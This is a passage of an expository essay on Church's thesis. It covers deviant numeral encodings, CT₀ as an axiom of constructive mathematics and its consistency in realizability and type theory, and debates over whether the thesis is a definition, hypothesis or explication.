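Church's thesis is about functions of numbers, but clerks and machines handle only signs, so someone has to decide which signs stand for which numbers. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, gives the example of a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks let n + 1 strokes stand for n, so that 0 has a numeral too, and then the same machine computes 2n + 1. Machines can compute the same set of functions under either convention, but stranger conventions can change which functions are computable.

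### A notation that contains the answers

Number the Turing machines from 0 and start each on a blank tape. Now write every number in decimal, followed by the letter s if the machine with that number eventually stops and r if it runs forever. Suppose that machine 0 runs forever and machine 1 stops, so that the first two numerals are 0r and 1s. The halting function, which has the value 1 for machines that stop and 0 for the others, is not general recursive. In the new notation, two instructions are enough to calculate it:

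- If the numeral ends in s, replace it with 1s.
- If the numeral ends in r, replace it with 0r.

A clerk could follow these instructions without any ingenuity, as could a very small Turing machine, and every answer would be right. Given 47r, the answer is 0r, which means that machine 47 never stops. Copeland and Proudfoot (2003) described several ways of "solving" the halting problem by a choice of notation in *Deviant Encodings*, a conference talk. In one version, which Quinon (2020) retells in *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an omniscient programmer "winks at us" whenever the machine is one that stops, just as the letter s marks such machines here.

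One might complain that nobody can tell in general which strings are genuine numerals, since either 13s or 13r is a fake. But the trick also works with ordinary decimal numerals. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro gave the recipe in a 1982 paper, "Acceptable Notation". Let the even numerals stand for the machines that stop, in order, and the odd numerals for the machines that do not. If the first three machines that stop are 1, 4 and 5, and the first three that run forever are 0, 2 and 3, the notation begins like this:

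| Numeral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number it stands for | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The clerk can tell whether a machine stops by checking whether its numeral is even. The same method works for any yes-or-no question about numbers that has infinitely many "yes" answers and infinitely many "no" answers. If there are only finitely many of one kind, the clerk can check a list of them written in ordinary decimal. So "calculable in some notation" is far too generous a standard.

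Requiring a function to be calculable in every notation is far too strict. Shapiro proved that the only functions that meet this requirement are those that, with at most finitely many exceptions, are constant or return their argument unchanged. Even adding 1 fails. In a notation that marks each numeral to show whether the machine with that number stops, getting from 12s to the next numeral requires finding out whether machine 13 stops.

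Some functions are not calculable under any choice of numerals. Boker and Dershowitz (2008), in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains*, mention a function that permutes the numbers in cycles. For n ≥ 1, it has a cycle of length n exactly when machine n never stops. Changing the numerals does not change the lengths of the cycles, so a clerk who could list the numerals and calculate the function could list all the lengths by following each cycle back to its start. But no general recursive function lists the machines that never stop.

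### Counting as the test

Shapiro began with two informal requirements. A person who has a number in mind should be able to write its numeral, and a person who sees a numeral should be able to tell which number it stands for. The letter notation meets the second requirement, since one can ignore the letter, but it fails the first. Shapiro was not satisfied with these requirements, because "having a number in mind" seems to mean knowing the number apart from any notation, and it is unclear what that would be.

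A notation for numbers is acceptable if an effective method can turn the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next number. Decimal, binary and Roman numerals meet this condition, as do the letters that label the columns of a spreadsheet.

Suppose that each number has exactly one numeral in an acceptable notation N. Then the functions that one can calculate in N are the same as those that one can calculate in decimal:

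1. To translate n from decimal into N, start with N's numeral for 0 and move to the next numeral n times.
2. To translate a numeral from N into decimal, start with N's numeral for 0 and keep moving to the next one until the given numeral appears. The number of moves is the number it stands for. The search ends because every numeral stands for some number.
3. Suppose a method calculates a function in N. To calculate the function in decimal, translate the argument into N, apply the method, and translate the result back. The converse works the same way.

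For instance, if A stands for 0 in the spreadsheet notation, counting past Z gives 28 for AC. The proof shows that when Turing machines carry out all these steps, every acceptable notation yields exactly the general recursive functions.

Adding 1 is general recursive, so any notation that yields all the general recursive functions must be acceptable, and no weaker condition would be enough. The letter notation is not acceptable. If a machine could count in it, the machine could find the halting function's value at 47 by starting at 0r, counting to the numeral for 47 and reading its letter. The same method would work for every number, so the halting function would be general recursive, which it is not.

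### Whole systems instead of single functions

In the letter notation, a machine can compute the halting function but cannot add 1. Boker and Dershowitz concluded that one should judge whether a function is computable only together with the other functions that can be computed in the same notation. They therefore state the Church-Turing thesis for whole models of computation, each a set of functions on the same objects. On this reading, no effective model can compute more than Turing machines can, however one represents its objects.

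This version would be worthless if some notation let Turing machines compute an additional function while still computing all the others. Boker and Dershowitz (2005) ruled this out in *Comparing Computational Power*. For functions of whole numbers, Shapiro's argument gives a quick proof. If Turing machines can compute all the general recursive functions in a notation with one numeral for each number, then they can add 1 in that notation. The notation is therefore acceptable, so the functions that Turing machines can compute in it are exactly the general recursive functions.

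A change of notation can let weaker machines compute more functions. A register machine with only two registers cannot square the number it is given. But Marvin Minsky proved that if one represents n by 2ⁿ, two registers are enough to compute every general recursive function. The machine cannot convert n to 2ⁿ itself, so whoever prepares the input must do the conversion. Turing machines can translate between acceptable notations themselves.

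The question of representation also comes up when one applies Turing's definition to formulas, manifolds or anything else that is not a number. Usually one matches the objects with numbers, as Gödel numbering does, and calls a function of the objects computable if the matching function of numbers is. In 1960 the logician Richard Montague pointed out that which functions count as computable then depends on the matching. He objected that the natural restriction to "effective" matchings relies on a notion that still needs an analysis and seems to be the same as computability. Church's theorem about normal forms also depends on the matching. If Church had given even numbers to the lambda formulas with a normal form and odd numbers to the rest, a general recursive function could have told them apart, though nobody could have worked out the numbers.

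In *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, Boker and Dershowitz (2022) instead rely on structure. They extend Turing-computability to any countable domain that has a structure by matching it with the numbers in a way that preserves that structure. The whole numbers have such a structure because they start at 0 and each is followed by the next. Without this order, nothing distinguishes the set of numbers that stand for machines that stop from the set of even numbers. Both sets are infinite and leave out infinitely many numbers, so renaming the numbers can turn one set into the other.

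### Rescorla's charge of circularity

Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing analysed the concept of a calculable function of numbers. Turing's limits concern what a clerk can see, remember and change, not what the symbols mean, so a clerk who works in Shapiro's even-and-odd notation respects them all. At best, Turing showed that machines can carry out every rule-governed transformation of strings, from which it does not follow that every calculable function of numbers is general recursive.

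To close the gap, Rescorla also requires that the clerk be able to find out mechanically which number a numeral stands for. Suppose the clerk can calculate a function f. Given a row of strokes, the clerk can determine which number it stands for, calculate f for that number, and write the value in strokes. This is a rule-governed transformation of strings, so by Turing's argument a machine can carry it out, and f is general recursive.

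This is fine as an argument for the thesis, but it is circular as an analysis of calculability, because it explains calculating one number from another in terms of calculating a number from a numeral. One can avoid the circularity by defining calculation in terms of a particular notation, such as strokes. But the Babylonians calculated in base 60, and nothing in the idea of calculation favours strokes over their numerals. According to Rescorla, such a definition picks out the right functions but does not identify what all numerical calculations have in common.

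Shapiro's condition seems to avoid both problems. Moving to the next numeral is an operation on strings, and Turing's account of strings does not depend on numbers. One can therefore explain calculation with strings first, then acceptable notations, and then calculation with numbers. Rescorla grants that this comes much closer to an analysis than its rivals, but points out that the condition is too weak if a number may have several numerals.

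The clerk who wrote "ψ(47)" shows why. Suppose that we admit such expressions alongside the decimal numerals, and also "ψ(47) + 1", "ψ(47) + 1 + 1" and so on. One can always get to a numeral for the next number by writing "+ 1", yet there is no general method for telling which number an expression stands for. Rescorla's own example uses only strokes. Let Y be an infinite set of numbers that is not recursive, with the members 0, y₁, y₂ and so on in increasing order, and let n strokes stand for the nth number in the sequence

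0, y₁, 1, y₂, y₁ + 1, 2, y₃, y₂ + 1, y₁ + 2, 3, …

The position of the next number follows a fixed pattern, so a clerk can add 1 without knowing any of the numbers. But a clerk who could read the numerals could decide which numbers belong to Y. Step 2 of the proof fails here because counting up from 0 reaches a numeral for every number but misses some numerals.

One can repair the condition by also requiring a method for telling whether two numerals stand for the same number. The clerk then counts until he reaches a numeral that stands for the same number as the given one. Rescorla agrees that the repaired condition admits the right notations, but replies that we can see this only because we notice that it lets the clerk work out which number a numeral stands for. He holds that this ability is what makes a notation fit for calculation in the first place.

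### The replies

In *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2010) defend Turing's analysis with what they call "Turing's Notational Thesis". The thesis is that a human computer who uses strokes can do the equivalent of any numerical work that a human computer can do. If this is true, a definition in terms of strokes leaves nothing out, even though hardly anyone calculates with strokes.

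Rescorla answered in 2012 that strokes are useless for large numbers. Writing the value of 52⁴, for example, takes 7,311,616 of them. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, reply that this is irrelevant for a clerk with unlimited time and paper, which a clerk computing Ackermann's function must also be granted. They are right, but the Notational Thesis has a more serious weakness. A clerk using the even-and-odd notation always gets the right answers about halting, which no clerk using strokes can do. The Notational Thesis is therefore true only if the first clerk is not really calculating, and one still has to explain why not.

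Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels offer a reason. They borrow Saul Kripke's term "buck-stopper" for a term that leaves no need to ask "But which number is that?" For most readers, 24 is a buck-stopper but a row of twenty-four strokes is not. For a tireless clerk, the strokes are also a buck-stopper because they display the number directly. So is any notation the clerk can count in, since whole numbers are used to say how many things there are or which place something has in a row.

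If a whole number is nothing more than a place in the sequence that starts at 0, then counting up to a numeral is a way of finding out which number it stands for, not just a sign that one could find out. This is a good answer to the complaint that Shapiro's condition misses the point, but it depends on a view of what numbers are, which Turing's analysis of the clerk does not supply.

Quinon doubts that analysis can remove the circularity. She finds deviant cases among strings, among numbers and in the relation between them, and thinks that at some point we have to decide which meaning we intend. Rescorla disagrees about strings, arguing that a string of three strokes has a built-in connection with any three marks on paper, while the number 3 has no such connection with any numeral. In *Implicit and Explicit Examples of the Phenomenon of Deviant Encodings* (2020), Quinon recommends giving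 up analysis for what Rudolf Carnap called explication, which replaces an inexact concept with an exact one that need not have the same meaning.

### Does the difficulty touch the thesis?

None of this is evidence against Church's thesis. The general recursive functions can be defined by composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search, without mentioning numerals, so the content of the thesis does not depend on notation. The letter notation is not a counterexample either, because a clerk who wants to know whether machine 47 stops would have to know the answer already to write the question in that notation. The proofs of unsolvability are also unaffected, since they need only the truth of the thesis.

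The difficulty does affect Gandy and Sieg's stronger claim that Turing's account of the clerk tells us what "calculable" means. Rescorla is willing to accept this claim for strings. For numbers, one has to add that the clerk can read and write the numerals, or at least count with them. People who calculate take this modest addition for granted, but it is not among the limits Turing sets on the clerk.

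The choice of notation matters more with real numbers, even among notations that people actually use. Suppose two machines print decimal expansions that begin 0.333 and 2.666, and a clerk has to write down the sum. The first digit is 3 if a later pair of digits produces a carry, and 2 if a pair that adds up to less than 9 comes first. As long as every pair adds up to exactly 9, the clerk cannot write anything. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels point out that addition is therefore not computable in this notation. If the machines instead produce fractions that approach each number at a known rate, the clerk can add the fractions in pairs.

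## Church's thesis as an axiom of constructive mathematics

Among constructive mathematicians, who accept that something exists only if they can find it, "Church's thesis" is also the name of a formal axiom, usually abbreviated CT₀:

∀x ∃y A(x, y) → ∃e ∀x ∃z [T(e, x, z) ∧ A(x, U(z))].

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", → "if … then" and ∧ "and". A can be any formula about two numbers, and e is the number of a program. As in Kleene's normal form theorem, T checks the derivation numbered z and U reads off its result. The whole formula means that if for every x there is a y such that A(x, y), then some program finds such a y from each x. Systems with variables for functions also have a shorter version, CT, under which every function from whole numbers to whole numbers has a program.

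Church's 1935 claim was about functions that have an effective method. CT₀ covers every statement of the form "for every x there is a y", without mentioning methods. Since it is a formula, one can refute it or add it to a formal system. Getting from the informal thesis to CT₀ requires the further premise that anyone who proves such a statement constructively has an effective method for finding y. Péter's circularity objection does not apply to CT₀, because the axiom is not meant to define what a method is.

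### The conflict with excluded middle

A classical mathematician can accept Church's thesis but must reject CT₀. Let H(x) mean that Turing machine number x, started on a blank tape, eventually stops.

1. By the law of excluded middle, for every x either H(x) or not H(x).
2. So for every x there is a y that is 1 if machine x stops and 0 if it does not.
3. By CT₀, some program finds this y from each x.
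4. That program calculates the halting function, which is not general recursive.

CT₀ therefore refutes the statement "for every x, H(x) or not H(x)". No single machine is a counterexample, however, because constructive logic proves that "H(x) or not H(x)" cannot be false for any x. If it were false, H(x) would be false, so "not H(x)" would be true, which would make "H(x) or not H(x)" true. *An Introduction to Categorical Proof Theory* (2024) uses essentially this example to show that a general statement can be refutable even though none of its instances is. In classical logic that would be a contradiction, but constructively the general statement is stronger, because it requires a uniform way of deciding all the instances.

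### Kleene's realizability

In 1945 Kleene published an interpretation of arithmetic that shows that CT₀ is consistent with constructive logic. It assigns to a formula the numbers that "realize" it, which encode the information a constructive proof should provide.

| Formula | What realizes it |
|---|---|
| A true equation | Any number |
| A false equation | Nothing |
| B and C | A pair: a realizer of B and a realizer of C |
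| B or C | A pair: 0 and a realizer of B, or 1 and a realizer of C |
| There is a y such that B(y) | A pair: a number n and a realizer of B(n) |
| If B, then C | A program that turns every realizer of B into a realizer of C |
| For every x, B(x) | A program that gives, for each n, a realizer of B(n) |

(Pairs and programs count as numbers here, by Gödel numbering. "Not B" is short for "if B, then 0 = 1", so it has a realizer exactly when B has none.)

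A program that realizes the statement "for every x there is a k such that x = 2k or x = 2k + 1" might return the pair (3, (1, 0)) when given the input 7. The 3 is the value of k, the 1 indicates the second alternative, and the 0 is an arbitrary realizer of the true equation 7 = 2 × 3 + 1.

Heyting arithmetic consists of the usual axioms for whole numbers with constructive logic. All its axioms have realizers, and its rules preserve this property. CT₀ also has a realizer. Suppose that r realizes "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)". Given n, the program r produces a number m together with a realizer of A(n, m). "Run r on n and keep the first number" is also a program, and its number is the e that CT₀ requires. A search finds the derivation z, and r has already supplied the realizer of A(n, m). These steps are all mechanical given r, so some program carries them out, and that program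 realizes CT₀.

Every theorem of Heyting arithmetic with CT₀ added therefore has a realizer. Since 0 = 1 has none, it is not a theorem. The statement "for every x, H(x) or not H(x)" has no realizer either, because its realizer would be a program that decides which machines stop.

The argument depends on what the realizers are allowed to do. *Modified realizability subtoposes and total Weihrauch reducibility* (2026) studies realizers that can also consult an oracle, an outside source of answers, and proves that for many oracles CT₀ has no such realizer.

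### Kleene's tree and Brouwer's fan theorem

The axiom also conflicts with Brouwer's fan theorem, which does not depend on classical logic. The theorem concerns binary trees. A binary tree is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s such that one can decide which strings belong to it, and every beginning of a string in the set is also in the set. The theorem states that if every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s eventually leaves the tree, then there is a fixed length by which they have all left.

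Kleene found a tree for which this fails if every sequence has a program. Let φₙ be the nth partial recursive function. A string of length k belongs to Kleene's tree if its entry at place n (counting from 0) differs from φₙ(n) whenever n is below k and the calculation of φₙ(n) ends within k steps. Suppose the calculation of φ₀(0) takes 500 steps and yields 1. A string that begins with 1 can then belong to the tree only if it has fewer than 500 entries.

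The tree contains strings of every length k. To find one, run the first k calculations φₑ(e) for k steps each and choose entries that differ from any results. But no computable sequence stays in the tree forever. If φₑ computes the sequence, its entry at place e is φₑ(e), so an initial segment long enough for that calculation to finish is not in the tree. Therefore, if every sequence is computable, every sequence eventually leaves the tree, but there is no length by which all of them have left. *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (Forster 2020) gives a machine-checked version of this argument.

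A classical mathematician concludes that the tree contains an infinite sequence without a program. Brouwer accepted the fan theorem for a different reason. He allowed sequences whose entries a person chooses freely, one after another, without following a rule. A number assigned to such a sequence can depend on only finitely many entries, since the rest do not exist yet. Forster shows that this continuity principle also contradicts CT. If one could assign a program to each sequence of numbers after seeing only some of its entries, two sequences that agree on those entries and differ later would get the same program.

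### Three schools

Andrei Markov, who invented the string-rewriting algorithms, led a school of Russian constructivists who took mathematical objects to be algorithms. They accepted Church's thesis as an axiom, along with Markov's principle, which states that if a machine cannot run forever, it stops. The principle is controversial among constructivists because it permits a search with no limit known in advance, given a proof that the search cannot fail.

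Brouwer's followers have to reject CT because they allow sequences of free choices. The American analyst Errett Bishop, whose constructive mathematics dates from the 1960s, neither adopted nor rejected it. *From foundations to applications* (2026) notes that Bishop opposed identifying constructive mathematics with computable mathematics, although his mathematics is compatible with CT. Because of this compatibility, he cannot have proved the negation of CT. He cannot have proved CT either, because every theorem he proved is also acceptable to a classical mathematician.

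The intermediate value theorem illustrates Bishop's distinction between being true of computable objects and being proved constructively. If a computable continuous function is negative at 0 and positive at 1, then it has a computable zero between them. The usual proof has two cases. If some fraction between 0 and 1 is a zero, that fraction is the required number. If none is, one can approximate a zero as closely as desired by repeatedly halving the interval and checking the sign at the midpoint. The theorem is therefore true of computable numbers and functions, but this proof isn't constructive, because there is no general way to tell which case applies.

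Staying neutral on CT seems the most sensible policy for someone who wants as many people as possible to be able to use their theorems. But without CT, a constructivist cannot prove that any problem is unsolvable in the absolute sense. For example, they can show that no *program* decides which machines halt, but not that no *function* does.

### Programs that contain their own code

Proof assistants are programs that check proofs step by step. Several are based on type theories in which a proof is itself a program. The best-known such theory is Per Martin-Löf's, which is the basis of Agda. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are based on a related theory.

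Every particular function defined in such a theory without extra assumptions has a program, which one can extract from the definition. In the slides *The Rocq Library of Undecidability Proofs*, Forster calls this Church's rule. The axiom CT does not follow automatically from this rule, because it requires a proof within the theory that an arbitrary function f has a program, and that proof cannot use the definition of f.

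How hard it is to add CT to type theory consistently depends on what "there is" means in CT. Type theory has a weak form, which asserts only that an object exists, and a strong form, which supplies the object for use in later constructions. Andrew Swan and Taichi Uemura showed in 2019 that CT with the weak form is consistent even with univalence, a principle by which equivalent structures are equal. *Oracle modalities* (2024) extends this result to a stronger axiom that also covers functions that are undefined for some arguments.

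The strong form of CT provides an operation that turns each function into a program for it. Forster proves that this is incompatible with extensionality, the principle that functions with the same values are equal. Since programs are numbers, we could decide whether a function f is 0 everywhere by comparing its program with the program for the constant function 0. If the programs are the same, so are the functions' values. If f is 0 everywhere, extensionality makes it equal to the constant function, so the operation gives both the same program. The comparison would therefore work for every f, but CT implies that no function can decide this for every f.

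Martin-Löf's theory does not assume extensionality, but for a long time nobody knew whether it was consistent with the strong form. Yamada (2020), in *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III*, announced a consistency proof that interprets the theory using games. Pédrot (2024), in *Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis*, still treated the problem as open and solved it by a different method. The best earlier result he cited was for a version of the theory without the rule that allows replacing part of a function's definition with something equal.

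Pédrot added three operations to the theory. The first takes a function f and returns a program for it, the second counts the steps this program needs for an argument n, and the third supplies a proof that the result is f(n). There were two difficulties:

- The expression for f may contain a variable that stands for something unknown, so that there is no definite program yet. In that case the operations wait until something replaces the variable.
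- Two expressions that work out to the same thing must get the same program. Pédrot therefore works out the normal form of the expression first and uses its Gödel number. This is possible because every expression in Martin-Löf's theory has a normal form, unlike in Church's lambda-calculus.

With the usual definition of addition, for example, the functions λx[x + 2] and λx[x + (1 + 1)] have the same normal form and get the same program. The function λx[2 + x] gets a different program, because one cannot carry out the addition without knowing x. It has the same values as λx[x + 2], so extensionality fails, as Forster's argument requires.

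Pédrot calls the solution "disappointingly simple". He proved that the extended theory is consistent and that every calculation in it ends. *When Proofs Meet Programs*, a commentary on the paper, stresses that he also had to ensure that any expression for a number still works out to a numeral if it contains no free variables. Coq checked the proofs, except for Pédrot's assumption that the theory can express an interpreter for its own programs. He considers this obvious on paper and far too laborious to formalise.

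### Computability without machines

The axiom's practical use is in proofs about computability. Textbook proofs save work by appealing to Church's thesis, but a proof assistant cannot check these appeals. In the 1980s Fred Richman proposed assuming an axiom similar to CT instead, and Andrej Bauer later developed this approach, which is called synthetic computability theory. To show that a set is decidable, one then only has to define a function that decides it, because the axiom guarantees a program that computes the function.

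Careful checking is useful in this field. In 1932 Gödel claimed without proof that his decision method for a certain class of first-order formulas could be extended to allow formulas with an equals sign. Other results came to depend on this claim, but in 1984 Warren Goldfarb proved that the class has no decision method once the equals sign is allowed.

Computability theorists use the law of excluded middle all the time, but the halting argument shows that it contradicts CT₀. With CT, which is about functions, the argument also needs an axiom of choice, because excluded middle gives only a y for each x and we have to combine these values into a function. Constructivists often take such an axiom for granted. Rocq's type theory does not prove one, even when there is only one suitable y for each x, so Forster conjectured in 2020 that CT and excluded middle are consistent together in that theory.

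In a 2025 talk, *Synthetic Mathematics for the Mechanisation of Computability Theory and Logic*, Forster described the axioms of synthetic computability as compatible with excluded middle in this setting. This improves on Markov's position, because one can assume that every function has a program and still reason classically about which machines stop. However, "function" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary mathematics, so the rule "1 if machine x stops, 0 if not" defines a relation but not a function. Forster and his colleagues have used the approach to check Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, among other results. In *Not Choosing Is Still a Choice*, Baillon, Forster and colleagues (2026) recommend doing constructive mathematics without any axioms of choice, partly for the benefit of synthetic computability.

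### Finding things in classical arithmetic

One can also keep classical arithmetic and add a symbol for what people can know. Stewart Shapiro did this in 1985 in a system called epistemic arithmetic, which William Reinhardt introduced independently. In it, □B means roughly that an ideal mathematician could prove B. Whatever is knowable is true, the consequences of what is knowable are knowable, and whatever is knowable can be known to be knowable. "There is a y such that B(y)" has its ordinary classical meaning, while "there is a y such that □B(y)" means that we can find such a y.

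*Flagg realizability in arithmetic* reports that Shapiro translated Heyting arithmetic into this system. Goodman, in *Epistemic arithmetic is a conservative extension of intuitionistic arithmetic*, showed that the translation adds nothing: a translated formula is provable only if Heyting arithmetic proves the original. The system also has its own version of Church's thesis, which Halbach and Horsten (2000), in *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT*, write in essentially this form:

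□∀x ∃y □A(x, y) → ∃e ∀x ∃z [T(e, x, z) ∧ A(x, U(z))].

One version of Church's thesis is that if we can know that for every x we can find a suitable y, then some program finds such a y for each x. Robert Flagg proved in 1985 that this principle is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and others have since found simpler proofs.

The halting problem does not refute the epistemic thesis. Classical logic proves that for every x the question of whether machine x stops has a correct answer, but not that for every x somebody could know the answer. The thesis does not contradict Kalmár's belief that correct reasoning can settle every such question, but it implies that nobody can ever know he was right, because that knowledge would yield a program for the halting function.

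It is unclear whether the formula expresses Church's thesis. Horsten (1998), in *In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic*, argues that some of the proposed formalisations are plainly incorrect, and that it was still an open question whether a refined version of Flagg's is adequate. One reason for doubt is that □, like Kalmár's procedure, allows proof by any means, including ingenious ones.

### What follows from consistency

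Heyting arithmetic is consistent with CT₀, but it is also consistent with the law of excluded middle, which turns it into ordinary arithmetic and refutes CT₀. Consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer CT₀ to excluded middle. Kleene's interpretation is not evidence for CT₀ either, because it defines realizers as recursive programs and so would leave out any other way people had of calculating.

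The consistency proofs rule out one kind of counterexample to Church's thesis. Nobody can prove in Heyting arithmetic both that for every x there is a y such that A(x, y) and that no program computes such a y from x. Pédrot's theorem extends this result to Martin-Löf's much richer theory. A constructive proof that some function has no program would therefore need principles that these systems lack.

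Brouwer accepted principles that contradict the axiom, but they do not provide a counterexample to the informal thesis, because a freely chosen sequence, like one produced by tossing a coin, does not come from an effective method. Refuting Church's thesis by way of the axiom would require a function that no program computes, together with a constructive proof from which a clerk could calculate the function's values by rote.

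## Definition, hypothesis or explication

Unlike the axiom CT₀, Church's original thesis contains the informal term "effectively calculable". Its founders disagreed about what kind of claim the thesis is, and the answer determines what could count as a reason for accepting it.

| If the thesis is … | Can it be false? | What could justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| a stipulation about a word | No | Nothing, and it needs nothing |
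| a hypothesis about human powers | Yes | Failed attempts to refute it |
| a statement about a vague notion | Yes | Evidence, but not proof |
| a statement about a sharp concept | Yes | Analysis of the concept, perhaps a proof |
| an explication | No, but it can be a bad choice | Closeness to the old notion, and usefulness |
| the sharpening of an unfinished notion | Only about cases that earlier usage had settled | Argument for those cases, decision for the rest |

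### Church's definition

Church's definition would be attractive as a pure stipulation, because if "effectively calculable" means "general recursive", then Theorem XVIII shows without further assumptions that the problem about normal forms is unsolvable.

But this conclusion would be about Church's term, which did not exist when Hilbert asked for a method. If someone in 1927 had defined "effectively calculable" as "primitive recursive", Ackermann's 1928 proof would have established that his function is not effectively calculable, even though a clerk could still have calculated its values from the equations.

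Church's arguments for his definition show that he wanted more than this. Kleene explained in 1952 that even a definition needs such arguments, because without them the theory built on it might lack the significance its author intended. Gödel seems to have had a similar complaint about Church's first proposal. According to Martin Davis, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gödel thought one should first show that "the generally accepted properties" of calculability lead to the chosen class of functions.

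### Post's working hypothesis

Post wanted to keep the thesis open to refutation. In a footnote to his 1936 paper, he granted that Church and others had already taken the identification "considerably beyond the working hypothesis stage". But he thought that calling it a definition hid "a fundamental discovery in the limitations of the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" and made people forget to keep checking it. If the checking went well, the hypothesis would become a natural law. Only then, he thought, would Church's results about recursive functions support conclusions about all methods of solving problems.

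Church reviewed Post's paper in 1937. He objected that effectiveness in the ordinary sense had no exact definition, and that Post's hypothesis therefore "has not an exact meaning". Church thought that defining effectiveness as computability by any machine that meets certain restrictions of finiteness would be "an adequate representation of the ordinary notion" and would remove the need for a working hypothesis.

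Church's reply to Post doesn't work. Post wanted to keep checking whether the definition adequately represents the ordinary notion, and Church treats that question as settled in half a sentence. It also counts against Church that his review of Turing, just above the review of Post, calls the same identification evident, since a claim can hardly be evident if it is too unclear to be a hypothesis.

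On Post's view, it is hard to say what checking the law consists of. Physicists test a law by measuring, but nobody could test Post's law by recording the results of people's calculations, because any finite table of results fits some general recursive function. A critic would have to present a method, and others would then have to judge whether it is effective. In the dispute about Kalmár's search, for example, both sides knew what the procedure was but disagreed about whether it counted as a method of calculation. Post's own plan, to reduce wider descriptions of his worker to the simple one, was mathematical too.

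Smith (2007), reviewing the essay collection *Church's Thesis after 70 Years* under the same title, separates two claims. The first, that every function human beings can compute is general recursive, may well be empirical. The second, Church's thesis, concerns only functions that have an effective method, so discovering that people can compute other functions by other means would not refute it. Post was right that the thesis might turn out to be false, but that does not make it a law of nature, since a conjecture about prime numbers might also turn out to be false.

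### Kleene's argument that no proof is possible

For much of the twentieth century most logicians held that the thesis is true or false but beyond proof. Kleene gave the standard reason in 1952, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The original notion of effective calculability is "a somewhat vague intuitive one", and so "the thesis cannot be proved". What it needs instead is evidence, such as his own inductive argument. His argument against proof has three premises:

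1. "Effectively calculable" is a vague, intuitive term.
2. Church's thesis contains this term.
3. Nobody can prove a statement that contains a vague, intuitive term.

Elliott Mendelson attacked the third premise in 1990. In a passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote, he called it "completely unwarranted" to conclude that the thesis is unprovable merely because it equates a vague notion with a precise one. His best example is the converse of the thesis, which contains the same vague term and has a simple proof, set out by Smith. A clerk can plainly calculate the starting functions. If the clerk can calculate g and h, he can calculate g(h(x)) by working out h(x) and applying the method for g to the result. Similar reasoning covers primitive recursion and unbounded search, as long as the search always succeeds. These operations yield every general recursive function, so every general recursive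 function is effectively calculable.

Smith adds the theorem that some effectively calculable function is not primitive recursive. Textbooks prove it as a theorem, although it too contains the informal term "effectively calculable". The example is especially awkward for Kleene because it refutes a thesis of the same form as Church's, that every effectively calculable function is primitive recursive. If vagueness made proof impossible, no one could prove that a particular function is calculable, and so no one could refute either thesis.

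A defender of Kleene can reply that these proofs deal only with clear cases. "Tall" is a vague word, yet one can prove that a man of 2.10 metres is tall by measuring him. But nobody can prove that the tall people are exactly those over 1.83 metres, because ordinary usage sets no exact boundary. Church's thesis and its converse together do set one, so Kleene's third premise needs only a small change: nobody can prove that a term with borderline cases applies to exactly the members of a precisely defined class.

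The repaired premise is true, but Kleene now also has to show that some functions are borderline cases, and the vagueness of a term does not guarantee that. "Small" is vague, but "small even prime" applies to exactly one number, because 2 is the only even prime and is small by any standard. Smith makes the same point with the phrase "those guys over there", which may pick out exactly Kurt, Stephen and Alonzo. It does not help Kleene that his thesis is about all effective methods, including ones nobody has thought of, because the counting argument for uncalculable functions is also about all of them and needs only the premise that every method has a finite list of instructions.

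So Kleene's argument does not rule out a proof. That doesn't mean there is one, since a proof would need premises about effective methods that imply the thesis and that hardly anyone would deny. Janet Folina, whom Boker and Dershowitz quote, finds the evidence for the thesis convincing but still thinks it "simply not possible" to prove that an informal notion has a single precise formulation. Smith answers that she is free to reserve the word "proof" for deductions in an axiomatic system. The important question is whether anyone can argue for the thesis as compellingly as textbooks argue that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive.

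### Limits, functions and areas

Mendelson also pointed out that mathematicians had often replaced an informal notion with an exact one without calling the result a thesis. One of his examples is the limit of a sequence. The informal notion, that the terms get closer and closer to the limit, is inexact. The terms of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … get closer and closer to −1 as well as to their limit, 0, and the terms of 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, 0, … repeatedly move away from 0 even though it is their limit. The modern definition, which goes back to Karl Weierstrass, gives 0 as the only limit in both cases. It says that a number L is the limit if, for every distance, however small, all the terms from some point on lie within that distance of L.

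Another example is the definition of a function as a set of ordered pairs, under which doubling is the set of pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on. Mendelson observed that the concept of a set is no clearer than that of a function. He thought the notion of a partial recursive function likewise rests on ideas that are more familiar than effective calculability but just as vague. This weakens Kleene's contrast between a vague notion and an exact one, but perhaps less than Mendelson believed, because people who disagree about what a set is can still agree about whether a derivation from given equations is correct.

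Soare goes further and proposes that logicians adopt Turing's thesis as the definition of a computable function. An unnamed senior logician objected that a moment's thought shows Weierstrass's definition of continuity to be right, whereas Turing's thesis takes a lot of thought. Soare replied that what is a problem for one generation becomes an obvious definition for the next. Descartes, for example, declared that nobody could ever know the relation between curved and straight lines, but every calculus book now defines the length of a curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that logicians have resisted simply replacing the intuitive notion with the formal one, since otherwise they should have stopped speaking of intuitive calculability long ago.

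Soare's list of comparable definitions includes the area of a curved surface. Joseph Serret's calculus textbook defined this area as the limit of the areas of polyhedra inscribed in the surface. Around 1880 Hermann Schwarz showed that one can inscribe smaller and smaller triangles in an ordinary cylinder so that their total area grows without limit. Mathematicians already knew the area of a cylinder, so they gave up Serret's definition. A definition of a notion already in use can therefore be wrong, and calling Church's thesis a definition of this kind does not reduce the justification it needs.

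### A concept that was there to be seen

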